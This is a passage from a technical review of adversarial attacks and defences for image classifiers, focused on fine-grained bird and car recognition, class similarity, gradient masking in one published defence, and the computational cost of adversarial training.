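| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN (house-number digits) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

These figures leave out a few images, such as three photographs that appear twice in Restricted ImageNet, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog. No classifier can get both copies right, even without an attack.

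None of the four datasets is fine-grained. Restricted ImageNet merges ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, so two dog breeds count as the same class. But one of Yang and colleagues' control experiments gives a good idea of what a fine-grained measurement would find. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, which makes the classes as similar as possible. The closest pair of training images with different labels was still 0.125 apart, twice the separation needed for robustness to an attack at 8/255. The average distance to the nearest training image with another label hardly changed, falling from 0.479 with the true labels to 0.476 with random ones.

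The ℓ∞ distance between two separate photographs therefore depends mostly on pose, background, lighting and similar factors. Photographs of two sparrows on different branches will almost certainly differ by more than 16 brightness levels in at least one pixel, whatever their species. Bird photographs in a dataset would probably show ample separation between species, but that separation would be a poor measure of how hard the species are to tell apart. The limit matters more for images that could exist but are not in the dataset, such as the same sparrow in the same pose with another species' markings.

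Separation also doesn't mean that training will find the robust classifier. Yang and colleagues trained a network with access to the CIFAR-10 test images, and it reached 99.99% robust accuracy on them. This showed that ordinary network architectures can represent a robust classifier. With normal adversarial training, however, robust accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images.

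*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that this gap can be unavoidable. It constructs a family of classification problems, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A learner can easily reach 100% clean accuracy on all of them, because the sign of one input value always determines the label. But every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family, because that sign is a fragile cue and the robust rule varies between problems in a way the training data do not show.

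A classifier that gets both images in a close pair right also has to change its output steeply between them, as *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out. This makes the denominator in the boundary formula large. Similar species could push a network towards steep gradients in this way, even where the separation is well above 2ε.

### A small mark at two image sizes

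Shrinking a photograph can bring two classes closer together, so the effect of class similarity depends on image size. Suppose two bird species differ only in a 3×3-pixel mark in a 224×224 photograph, and the mark is 0.2 brighter in one species, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two photographs that are identical except for the mark are then 0.2 apart in ℓ∞ distance. A classifier that only checks whether the mark is brighter than the midpoint between the two species' brightness values could in principle withstand any change below 0.1, or about 25/255.

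Averaging 7×7 blocks shrinks both photographs to 32×32. If the mark falls inside one block, it fills 9 of that block's 49 pixels, so the contrast drops to 0.2 × 9/49 ≈ 0.037.

| | 224×224 | 32×32 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast of the mark | 0.2 | 0.037 |
| Pixels that differ | 9 | 1 |
| Limit on robustness, ℓ∞ | 0.1 (25/255) | 0.018 (4.7/255) |
| Limit on robustness, ℓ2 | 0.52 | 0.032 |
| The same limit as an MSE | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

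(The ℓ2 and MSE rows assume that the mark differs equally in all three colour channels.)

At the usual budget of 8/255, a classifier can be robust on both large photographs, but none can be robust on both small ones. The limit for the small photographs may be even lower than the table shows, because a randomly placed mark falls inside a single block only about half the time. If the mark straddles the corner where four blocks meet, the limit can drop to 2.1/255.

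This also shows the weakness of the shrink-first baseline. Shrinking a large photograph by averaging preserves the ℓ∞ robustness of a given small classifier, but there may be no robust small classifier for species that differ in a tiny mark. Larger marks lose less contrast when the photograph is shrunk. A 4×4 mark with the same initial contrast would have a limit of 8.3/255 after shrinking, just enough for the usual budget, and a difference in the colour of a whole wing would lose almost no contrast.

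But the advantage of the large image depends on the norm. An ℓ2 attacker can use the whole budget on the mark. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 corresponds to 3.5 at 224 pixels if the change per value stays the same, and erasing half the mark's contrast takes only 0.52, so the attacker succeeds at both sizes. The MSE limit for the large photograph is barely above the error from rounding an image to 256 brightness levels.

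These limits are also optimistic for real photographs, because a classifier has to find the mark on a bird in any pose, and an attacker can alter the rest of the picture to make the mark harder to find.

### Which classes fail under attack

Adversarially trained networks make many of their errors between similar classes. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 and ImageNet, and recorded the wrong labels the networks gave to attacked images. On all six datasets, the errors were concentrated in pairs of similar classes and went in both directions. For example, the networks labelled cats as dogs and dogs as cats, and on SVHN they confused the digits 6 and 8 with each other. They rarely confused animals with vehicles. On STL-10, whose ten classes are much like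 CIFAR-10's, they labelled almost no dogs as trucks.

Robust accuracy also varied between classes, from 25.3% for cats to 71.6% for cars on CIFAR-10 under PGD. The four vehicle classes averaged 66% and the six animal classes 43%. Image size, the number of classes and the number of training images per class were constant, so none of them can explain the gap.

Animals and vehicles differ in other ways, though. Tian and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are partly responsible, since they improved the robustness of the weakest class by changing only the background. A network can therefore treat classes as similar because their photographs were taken in similar places.

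In a more controlled test, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, trained one network on cats and four other animals, and another on cats and four non-animal classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. The cat images and the number of classes were the same in both, so the difference must come from the other four classes. In a similar test with two classes, the accuracy for birds rose as the other class changed from deer to horses to trucks.

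Lee and colleagues also compared each class's robust accuracy with its average distance to the other classes, and found a clear correlation. They found no correlation with the variance within a class, which earlier work had proposed as the cause of low robust accuracy. But they measured these distances inside an adversarially trained network. A network that fails to tell cats from dogs will place them close together, so the short distances could partly result from the errors. The correlation for CIFAR-10 is also based on only ten classes.

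Their theoretical model explains why an attack should widen the gap. It represents two classes as normally distributed clouds of points. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε has the same effect as moving each cloud towards the other by ε in every coordinate.

In a simplified version with equal spreads, suppose the boundary lies four standard deviations from the centre of each class for a dissimilar pair and two for a similar pair, and that the attack moves each image one standard deviation closer to the boundary. The error rate rises from 0.003% to 0.13% for the dissimilar pair and from 2.3% to 16% for the similar pair. The attack therefore adds about a hundred times as many errors for the similar pair.

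Lee and colleagues applied this idea to training. Their method gives a class with low accuracy more weight and a larger training budget, and reduces both for the classes that the network most often confuses with it. The baseline is TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

| Dataset | Average robust accuracy, before and after | Worst class, before and after |
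|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.8% → 49.1% | 21.3% → 30.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6% → 25.1% | 1.3% → 2.3% |
| STL-10 | 31.4% → 30.0% | 7.7% → 10.7% |

An earlier method that held back the easy classes, regardless of similarity, raised the worst CIFAR-10 class to only 25.8% and cut the average to 44.7%. The weakest class therefore seems to compete with its neighbouring classes. On CIFAR-100, the method barely helps the worst class, possibly because that class has too many neighbours or too few images.

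Which class is weakest depends on the networks. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, averaged over several robust CIFAR-10 networks and found the lowest robust accuracy for deer, not cats. However, "cat" was the most common wrong answer, and targeted attacks succeeded more often when the target was "cat" than when it was "deer". A network biased towards predicting "cat" will get more cats right and more deer wrong, so a class's accuracy partly reflects how readily the network predicts similar classes.

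### Where ImageNet errors land

ImageNet has many groups of similar classes. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) count 130 of its classes as canine in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They attacked 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, and studied the adversarial examples made using one network that a second network also misclassified. The second network gave about 71% of these examples one of the five labels it had ranked highest for the original photograph.

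The table compares how often the wrong label stayed in the same group with how often it would have by chance. The last two columns, calculated from the reported counts, show the number of photographs per class that all seven networks classified correctly and the number of successful adversarial examples per photograph, over both attacks and all pairs of networks.

| Group | Classes | Errors that stay in the group | By chance | Photographs per class | Adversarial examples per photograph |
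|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 19 | 21.3 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 33 | 11.6 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 25 | 12.2 |
| All of ImageNet | 1,000 | – | – | 19 | 15.2 |

When an attack changes the predicted label from one dog breed to another, the new label doesn't show that the attacker needed a smaller change to cause an error. If the other breeds had not been among the classes, the same attack might have changed the label to "cat" or "rug".

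The last column is more relevant here, and its results are less uniform. Dog photographs produced 40% more successful adversarial examples than the average photograph, but bird photographs produced fewer. ImageNet's birds are probably easier to tell apart than its dogs, since far more bird photographs per class passed the test of seven correct answers. They are therefore a poor substitute for a dataset with many kinds of sparrow.

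Ozbulak and colleagues also let PGD change each pixel value by up to 38/255, nearly five times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, because they wanted many adversarial examples that transferred between models. With a smaller limit, similar classes might account for a larger share of the errors.

### Similarity and the number of classes

An attacker has more wrong classes to target in a dataset with 200 classes than in one with ten, even if no two classes are especially alike. In the boundary formula, the distance to an error is a minimum over all wrong classes. Adding a class to a fixed linear classifier can therefore only reduce the distance or leave it the same.

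Adding classes can make many more images vulnerable. Suppose each wrong class has a 1% chance of being within the attacker's reach, independently of the others. With nine wrong classes, 9% of images are vulnerable, and with 199, 86% are. In practice the chances are correlated, because a change that turns a sparrow into one kind of finch will often bring it close to other finches too. Extra classes that are very different from the image add almost nothing to the risk.

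Lee and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fit the idea that more classes mean more errors, but they do not isolate the effect of the number of classes. With the same training method, the attack success rate, calculated from their accuracies, rises from 39% with ten classes to 56% with 100. However, CIFAR-100 also has fewer images per class (500 instead of 5,000), and many of its classes are similar to one another.

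Their test with cats and four other classes avoids this problem, but it uses only 32-pixel images. Imagenette and Imagewoof would allow the same comparison with larger photographs. Each is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes and roughly 9,000 training images. Imagenette's classes are easy to tell apart, such as churches, parachutes and a kind of fish, while Imagewoof's are all dog breeds.

A fair comparison would use the same architecture, image size and ℓ∞ budget for both sets of classes. It would also start from random weights, because a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to separate these classes. Clean accuracy will probably be lower for the dogs, so the comparison should report the attack success rate or, better, the smallest change that causes an error on each image. Since dogs often appear in similar places, one could also test photos of them on plain backgrounds.

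### Which errors should count

Robust accuracy counts all errors equally, but mistaking an oak for another kind of tree is usually less serious than mistaking it for a truck. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) propose counting only errors where the predicted class is outside the correct class's superclass, the broader group to which it belongs. CIFAR-100, for instance, has 20 superclasses of five classes each.

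An ordinary attack is a poor test of this kind of robustness because it stops at any wrong label it reaches. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, 39% of the errors from PGD stayed within the correct superclass, as did 36% of the errors on clean images, against about 4% by chance. The attack therefore seems to push images toward classes the network already confuses, not specifically toward serious errors.

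Ma and colleagues' own attack targets each of the 95 labels outside the superclass in turn and succeeds if any attempt works. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 with 200 attack steps.

| Training method | Ordinary PGD, class still right | Ordinary PGD, superclass still right | Attack must leave the superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 20.9% | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| The same, but aimed at labels outside the superclass | 16.8% | 40.8% | 21.0% |
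| TRADES | 26.5% | 41.3% | 28.8% |

Forbidding the four most similar labels raises accuracy by only two to four points from the first column to the last. The gain should be far larger if similar classes were the main reason for the network's vulnerability. Many errors do fall in similar classes, but an attacker who has to avoid them can usually push the image into a less similar one.

The true difference is probably somewhat larger. The attack in the last column tries up to 95 targets, while ordinary PGD makes a single attempt, so a more thorough attack would lower the numbers in the first column. Ma and colleagues also ran the stronger attack on only 1,000 images. A budget of 8/255 is large for CIFAR-100, so the nearest class may matter more at smaller budgets. Their results at 4/255 don't show whether it does, because the published accuracies under ordinary PGD are almost all identical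 to those at 8/255, which looks like a copying mistake.

Ma and colleagues propose a defence that uses one network to choose the superclass and 20 others to choose the class within it. Against the strongest attack, it raised accuracy by 0.4 points with PGD training (four images out of 1,000) and by 0.1 points with TRADES (one image out of 1,000). Clean accuracy with PGD training fell from 58.6% to 48.5%. They call the improvement significant, but these numbers do not support that.

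### Weaker guarantees for similar classes

Another option is to require less robustness between similar classes during training. *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* (Wang, Eykholt and colleagues, 2020) applies this to certified training, which aims to prove that no change within the budget can alter the label. For each training image, the method calculates a lower bound on how far the correct class's score exceeds each other class's score under any permitted change, and trains the network to make these bounds positive.

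With a single budget of 8/255 for all pairs of classes, the clean error of a small CIFAR-10 network rose from about 22% to 57%, and the network had a guarantee for only 30% of the test images. It mistook dogs for cats 33.5% of the time, but for cars only 7.5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that if the regions around a dog image and a cat image overlap, no network can label every point in both correctly. However, the CIFAR-10 training images that Yang and colleagues measured are far enough apart that the true regions around them do not overlap at 8/255. The regions that the training method estimates can still overlap, because its loose bounds make them larger. The obstacle on CIFAR-10 is therefore more likely to be the method and the network than the images.

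Their remedy groups classes whose weights in the last layer of an ordinary network are close together, the same weights whose difference appears in the boundary formula. Training then adds two losses. One demands a large budget, εᴼ, against classes in other groups, and the other a small budget, εᴵ, against classes in the same group:

$$L = L_{\text{outer}}(\varepsilon^{O}) + L_{\text{inner}}(\varepsilon^{I}).$$

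Another version uses a tree of networks. On CIFAR-10, the first network separates animals from vehicles with a strict guarantee, and later networks make finer distinctions with weaker guarantees. Wang and colleagues report that clean error fell by up to 9.63% on Fashion-MNIST, 30.89% on CIFAR-10 and 26.32% on CIFAR-100, while robustness between dissimilar groups stayed the same.

The approach makes most sense where the separation is too small. In the example of the 3×3 mark, the guarantee between the two species can be at most 4.7/255 in the shrunken photographs. Training could use a target of 4/255 for that pair, since 8/255 is impossible, and keep 8/255 against all other birds.

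The purpose of a fine-grained classifier, though, is to distinguish similar classes. Someone who wants to know whether an aeroplane is a 737-300 or a 737-400 gains nothing from a guarantee that the answer will be some kind of 737. If nearly all the classes are similar, requiring less robustness between similar classes also means using a smaller perturbation budget for almost every pair. The gain in clean accuracy may then be little more than the usual benefit of training against a weaker attack.

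Errors between similar classes can also be harmful. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that misreads a speed limit of 40 as 30, which is less dangerous than mistaking the sign for a stop sign. But a poisonous mushroom can look almost exactly like an edible one, and in that case the most similar classes are also the most harmful to confuse. The budget for each pair should therefore depend on how harmful it is to confuse the two classes, up to the limit that their separation allows.

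For datasets with a hierarchy, such as aircraft variants, families and manufacturers, reporting robust accuracy at each level would let readers focus on the errors that matter to them. Each level needs its own attack, because the CIFAR-100 results show how much an ordinary attack can overstate robustness at the broader level.

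## Attacks and defences tested on bird and car classifiers

Far fewer researchers have attacked bird and car classifiers than CIFAR-10 networks. Nakka and Salzmann described their 2020 paper as the first study of adversarial attacks on fine-grained recognition. It proposes an explanation for why these classifiers fail and a defence against the attacks. The defence seemed to match adversarial training without using any attacked images, but the results of one attack in the paper's tables undermine that claim.

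### Beaks and backgrounds

Nakka and Salzmann ran PGD on four photographs of black-footed albatrosses and looked at which image regions led to the wrong answers. They used two networks that show how each region contributes to a prediction. Attentional pooling computes a map for each class, showing how much each region counts towards that class. ProtoPNet learns prototypes, feature vectors that stand for small image regions such as a beak. It scores a class by how closely regions of the new image match that class's prototypes.

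Attentional pooling labelled all four birds as Laysan albatrosses, a related species. The network relied most on the beak for both species, and their beaks look much the same. ProtoPNet gave several different wrong labels. A similar beak also misled it in one photograph, and in another it matched a wing to a beak prototype. In the other two, it matched the background to a background prototype shared by many classes.

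They concluded that the regions that identify different species lie too close together in feature space, and that the network also uses regions that don't help identify the species. They argue that a minimal change is enough to make the network mistake one beak for the other, but they did not measure the size of the change. Four photographs of one species are also thin evidence, and even on these the two networks differ in where their errors fall.

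### The defence

The defence starts from a standard network such as VGG-16, which turns a photograph into a 7×7 grid of feature vectors. Two branches then process the grid.

The attention branch computes one map of how important each position is in general and one map per class. It multiplies each class map by the general map and averages the result over the grid to get a score for that class. The prototype branch compares all 49 feature vectors with up to ten prototypes per class. It weights each match by the attention at that position, so a match in the background, such as water, should count for little. It then uses the best match for each prototype to compute class scores.

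Nothing so far keeps the prototypes of different species apart, so training adds two losses. Let xₜ be the feature vector at position t, aₜ the attention there, and P the set of prototypes of the correct class:

$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_t a_t \min_{p\in P}\|x_t-p\|_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{separate}}=-\sum_t a_t \min_{p\notin P}\|x_t-p\|_2^2 .$$

The clustering loss pulls the important regions towards the nearest prototype of their own class, while the separation loss pushes them away from the nearest prototype of any other class.

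These losses do not prevent the background from being close to any prototype. The final version therefore also computes them with the attention maps of other images in the batch. When the bird in another image is in a different position, that image's map gives weight to the first image's background. In practice, each class usually ends up with one background prototype, which the attention weighting then removes from the decision.

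Most of the robustness comes from the clustering loss, although the paper's title refers to "maximal separation". The clustering loss has at least 125 times the weight of the separation loss in training. With the clustering loss alone, the attention branch kept 19.3% accuracy on birds under PGD at 8/255, compared with 21.8% with both losses and 0.0% with the separation loss alone. A network can reduce the separation loss simply by making all its features larger, which also makes the gradients larger.

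### Results on birds and cars

After training, one can use the full network or only the attention branch, which has the same architecture as attentional pooling. The table shows accuracy with VGG-16. The white-box attack is ten-step PGD at 8/255 with full knowledge of the network. The transferred attack uses perturbations computed on a different, plain VGG-16 classifier.

| Network | Birds, clean | Birds, white-box | Birds, transferred | Cars, clean | Cars, white-box | Cars, transferred |
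|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on clean images* | | | | | | |
| Attentional pooling | 78.0% | 11.7% | 9.6% | 91.2% | 6.9% | 12.5% |
| Defence, attention branch | 80.4% | 21.8% | 12.9% | 88.5% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 69.0% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Defence, full network | 73.2% | 30.1% | 15.4% | 83.8% | 32.9% | 23.4% |
| *Adversarially trained* | | | | | | |
| Attentional pooling | 54.9% | 16.9% | 54.6% | 86.2% | 50.8% | 85.1% |
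| Defence, attention branch | 63.1% | 28.0% | 66.3% | 84.8% | 51.1% | 84.5% |
| Defence, full network | 63.0% | 28.6% | 61.1% | 83.7% | 51.9% | 80.8% |

Under the white-box attack on birds, the attention branch trained on clean images beats adversarially trained attentional pooling, and adding adversarial training to the branch raises its robust accuracy to 28.0%. On cars, adversarial training does far better than the attention branch alone, and adding the branch to adversarial training gains only about a point with VGG-16. With VGG-19, a slightly deeper network, Nakka and Salzmann report a gain of 7.5 points on cars for the attention branch.

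### When the attacker with less information does better

The transferred attack lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. An attacker who knows the whole network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can always use the same perturbation. On birds, the attention branch's accuracy was 12.9% under the transferred attack and 21.8% under the white-box attack. The full network's accuracy under the two attacks was 15.4% and 30.1%, respectively, on birds, and 23.4% and 32.9% on cars.

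Nakka and Salzmann concluded the opposite, taking the lower success of transferred attacks compared with white-box ones as evidence against masking. Transferred attacks were less successful against the adversarially trained networks and ResNet-34, but not against the VGG-16 defence trained on clean images. They also argued that accuracy falls as the budget grows, but this doesn't rule out masking, since a partly masked gradient can still help an attacker.

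The budget of the transferred attack is unclear. The main text and the supplement give 8/255, but the table headers in the main paper give 2/255 for the VGG-16 version. The text is probably right, because the white-box attack at 2/255 left attentional pooling with 23.5% accuracy on birds, and a transferred attack of the same size is unlikely to have cut that to 9.6%. If the headers are right, the problem is worse, because an attack with a quarter of the budget and less information lowered accuracy more.

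Under the stronger attack, the attention branch has a robust accuracy of at most 12.9% on birds, below the 16.9% of adversarially trained attentional pooling. Its gain over ordinary attentional pooling shrinks from ten points to about three. The transferred attack was slightly stronger than the white-box one even on ordinary attentional pooling, so ten-step PGD was a rather weak attack to begin with. The full network also did worse than an ordinary ProtoPNet against the transferred attack on both datasets.

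The VGG-16 perturbations transferred poorly to ResNet-34, which is unsurprising for a different architecture. The white-box results show another warning sign, which is that accuracy barely fell when the perturbation budget quadrupled. On birds, the attention branch kept 22.5% accuracy at 2/255 and 19.8% at 8/255, whereas the adversarially trained version fell from 51.0% to 23.1%. It's hard to believe that a network trained only on clean images could withstand every 8/255 perturbation on a fifth of its test photographs. More likely, PGD got stuck before finding the perturbations that would fool it.

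One possible cause is a cross-entropy gradient that vanishes when the network is very confident, which Croce and Hein found elsewhere. The prototype branch could produce such confidence. Before the attention weighting, a perfect match with one prototype scores about 11.5, and each class has up to ten prototypes. If the correct class outscores every other class by 20, its probability is above 99.9999%. But the attention branch shows the same pattern without using prototypes at test time, so prototypes can't be the whole explanation.

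Two simple checks would help to settle this. One is to divide the network's outputs by a constant before computing the gradient. The other is to run an attack that uses no gradients. *REGroup*, another defence from 2020, included such an attack specifically to rule out masking. AutoAttack covers both checks. If anyone has re-tested the bird defence with it, the result is not well known. The defence would probably do poorly, since *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial robustness below 10% accuracy.

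A thorough test would also use attacks designed for this defence, either starting from the transferred perturbation or targeting the prototypes. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) targeted the prototypes of ordinary ProtoPNets by altering bird photographs so that the network matched a prototype of a head to the bird's stomach. Adversarial training made the network more resistant but significantly reduced its accuracy.

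The combination with adversarial training looks sounder. Transferred attacks do far less damage to it than white-box attacks, so it shows no similar sign of masking, and its 28.0% on birds may be a real improvement over 16.9%. However, in the table the attention branch scores higher on transferred attacks (66.3%) than on clean photographs (63.1%), which suggests that at least one of these figures is wrong.

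### Same image size, different robustness

Nakka and Salzmann trained their attentional pooling baselines for birds and cars with the same architecture, 224-pixel input and kind of adversarial training. The two datasets have almost the same number of classes (200 for birds and 196 for cars). Robust accuracy was 16.9% for birds and 50.8% for cars. The attack turned 69% of the correctly classified birds into errors, but only 41% of the correctly classified cars.

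Neither input size nor the number of classes can explain the 34-point gap between the car and bird classifiers, which is larger than the 29-point gap between Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and the bird classifier. The car classifier scored slightly above the CIFAR-10 network's 46% at the same nominal budget, though against a weaker attack. Large images and nearly 200 similar classes therefore don't by themselves reduce robust accuracy to the level seen on birds.

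Nobody measured whether the bird species are more alike than the car models, so the gap can't be attributed to class similarity either. Cars are rigid, while a bird can perch, swim or spread its wings, so photographs of one species vary more. The car dataset also has about 40% more training images per class. The advantage for cars disappears without adversarial training, as the white-box attack left ordinary attentional pooling less accurate on cars than on birds.

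### Perturbations built from bird attributes

PGD computes a new perturbation for every photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Shafiee and Elhamifar, in *Zero-Shot Attribute Attacks on Fine-Grained Recognition Models* (2022), argued that one pattern can't exploit the small differences between similar classes. They instead learned one pattern uₐ for each attribute, such as "red wing" or "spotted belly", and combined these into a pattern for each species c:

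$$e_c=\sum_a \omega_a^c\,u_a .$$

A learned function computes the weights ω, which lie between −1 and 1, from the species' attribute description. The attacker adds to the photograph the pattern for either the correct species or the species the classifier predicts. CUB describes its species with 312 attributes, so the method can also build a pattern for a species it has no photographs of.

They attacked four models designed to recognise species that have no training images. The table gives attack success rates on CUB, with species that have training images before the slash and species that don't after it. UAP and GAP are two earlier methods that learn a single pattern for all images.

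| Model | UAP, ℓ2 | GAP, ℓ2 | Attributes, ℓ2 | UAP, ℓ∞ | GAP, ℓ∞ | Attributes, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAZLE | 35 / 24% | 27 / 19% | 96 / 89% | 14 / 11% | 89 / 77% | 98 / 91% |
| DCN | 51 / 46% | 21 / 21% | 70 / 70% | 5 / 6% | 74 / 73% | 70 / 66% |
| CNZSL | 26 / 25% | 18 / 21% | 96 / 91% | 16 / 18% | 61 / 55% | 97 / 93% |
| CEZSL | 39 / 40% | 35 / 35% | 99 / 95% | 18 / 24% | 79 / 77% | 99 / 95% |

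The ℓ2 budget is 6 and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.06, or about 15/255, nearly twice the usual 8/255. The attribute patterns are by far the most effective under the ℓ2 budget. Under the ℓ∞ budget, they are also clearly the most effective on CNZSL and CEZSL, but a single pattern from GAP comes fairly close on DAZLE and does slightly better on DCN, so knowledge of attributes isn't always necessary. The method also needs attribute descriptions, which many datasets lack.

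Shafiee and Elhamifar's transfer results cast doubt on their view that DCN is the more robust model. In ℓ2, patterns learned on DCN itself fooled it on 70% of the photographs of species with training images, while patterns learned on CEZSL fooled it on 97%. On AWA2, a dataset of 50 animal classes, the figures were 8% and 62%. As with the bird defence, it seems hard to learn an attack from the network, but attacks learned on another model can still fool it.

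Many attacked photographs of grey catbirds, Arctic terns and Brandt's cormorants were misclassified as painted buntings, which are small, brightly coloured songbirds. Shafiee and Elhamifar attribute this to the patterns for a red breast and red wings, because few species have those features. A cormorant looks nothing like a bunting, so an attack on a fine-grained classifier doesn't have to make it choose the most similar species.

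### Stripes learned from CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) asked whether an attacker needs to know anything about the target's dataset, including its labels and image size. In one test, they used only CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on it to attack three CUB classifiers that took 112-pixel images.

Their first method, ICE, trains a substitute network for this purpose. The attacker changes the image to make the substitute's answer as uncertain as possible, which requires no label, and training adjusts the substitute until such changes also fool the CIFAR-10 network. The resulting noise looked much the same on every image and consisted mainly of three sine waves, one per colour channel. The second method, Sine Attack, therefore optimises only the waves:

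$$Z_j=\sin(a_j X+b_j Y+c_j),\qquad j\in\{\text{red, green, blue}\},$$

where X and Y are pixel coordinates. That makes nine numbers in total. The attack then shifts every value up or down by the full budget of 15 brightness levels, depending on the sign of the wave.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.4% | 22.7% | 32.6% |
| Best earlier method for each target | 45.9% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
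| ICE | 47.9% | 66.8% | 87.3% |
| Sine Attack | 50.3% | 92.5% | 95.2% |

These are attack success rates on images the targets had classified correctly. A pattern of coloured stripes tuned on 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images makes two of the bird classifiers fail on more than 90% of these photographs. The stripes are the same width in pixels at 112 as at 32, so more of them fit across the larger image. This suggests that the networks respond to texture at a fixed pixel scale. FGSM and most of the other older attacks had to shrink the photograph for the CIFAR-10 network and then enlarge the resulting noise, which makes the noise coarser and may partly explain why they did worse.

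The targets were weak, though, with clean accuracies between 48% and 55%, compared with about 80% for the bird classifiers above. The budget was also large. In a CIFAR-100 test with two further source datasets, cutting it from 15 to 8 levels lowered the Sine Attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 85.0% to 53.9%. The bird test also had no random-noise control, so some of the errors may come from stripes obscuring the plumage. Against four public ImageNet networks, the success rate was only 24% to 43%, even with the two extra source datasets. Those networks took larger images and were probably better trained, so the lower rates don't show that similar classes made the birds easier to attack.

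### Newer tests

Standards for testing defences have tightened since 2020. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing a defence with AutoAttack "an unwritten rule". *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats an older checklist that also includes adaptive attacks, which target the specific defence, and proof that the attack has converged.

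Testing practice is less uniform on fine-grained data. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) proposes another defence based on separating class prototypes and reports AutoAttack results, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) tests its defence on CUB and Stanford Cars with white-box attacks. Its networks learn distances between images and are tested on new classes, for which they have no class scores, so AutoAttack can't be applied without changes.

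*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) shows that measured robustness on Stanford Cars depends heavily on the choice of attack. It compared eight networks, seven of them pretrained without labels. One of these kept 14.2% accuracy under one PGD setting and 0.02% under another. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced all eight to zero accuracy, and Square Attack left none above 0.06%. Testing a defence only under the mildest setting would greatly overstate its robustness.

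Defences for models that link images with text depend on attention, as the 2020 bird defence does. Hai, Wang and Wei found in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) that attacks corrupt the attention maps meant to locate the distinguishing parts, so a defence meant to protect those parts may protect the wrong region. *Hierarchically Robust Zero shot Vision language Models* (2026) reports attacks on networks that earlier methods had adversarially trained on individual classes. The networks were not robust when classifying images into broader categories, and perturbations aimed at the broader category often changed the individual label as well.

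## What adversarial training costs on large images with many classes

Adversarial training gave the most reliable results on birds and cars, but it takes more computation than ordinary training, needs more training images to work well, and lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. Larger images mainly increase the computation. For a dataset like CUB, with about 30 photographs per species, the need for more images and the loss of accuracy are probably bigger problems.

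### Counting the computation

An ordinary weight update needs one forward and one backward pass, and each step of a PGD attack adds another pair. Training with a K-step attack therefore takes K + 1 pairs per update, so a seven-step attack should require eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

The measured factor by which training time increases is a little lower. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD training, a factor of 6.9. On CIFAR-100 the factor was 6.4. It is probably lower because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels and can skip those for the weights, which take roughly a third of the computation in a full pass.

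Image size multiplies the cost of every pass. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at each position of its input. For a map of H × W positions, a k × k filter, and C channels in and C′ out, that takes

$$H\cdot W\cdot k^2\cdot C\cdot C'$$

multiplications. Going from 32 to 224 pixels per side multiplies H · W by 49 in every layer of the same network. The factor K + 1 stays the same, so adversarial training is no more expensive relative to ordinary training on large images. But the two factors multiply. Per image, ten-step PGD training at 224 pixels costs 11 × 49 = 539 times as much as ordinary training at 32.

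People rarely use the same network at both sizes. A standard ImageNet ResNet shrinks a 224-pixel image to a 56×56 map before its first residual block, while the versions for CIFAR-10 keep the full 32×32. The ImageNet network's residual blocks therefore process only about three times as many positions. The number of classes has little effect on the amount of computation because it changes only the last layer. In a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, that layer takes about 2 million of the roughly 4 billion multiplications in a forward pass.

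A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and then compares every patch with every other, an operation called attention. With P patches and D numbers describing each patch, one layer takes about

$$12PD^2 + 2P^2D$$

multiplications. The first term covers the work on each patch separately, and the second covers attention. P grows with the number of pixels, so going from 32 to 224 pixels multiplies the first term by 49 and the second by 49², or 2,401. How much that raises the total depends on the patch size. For a common model size, D = 768:

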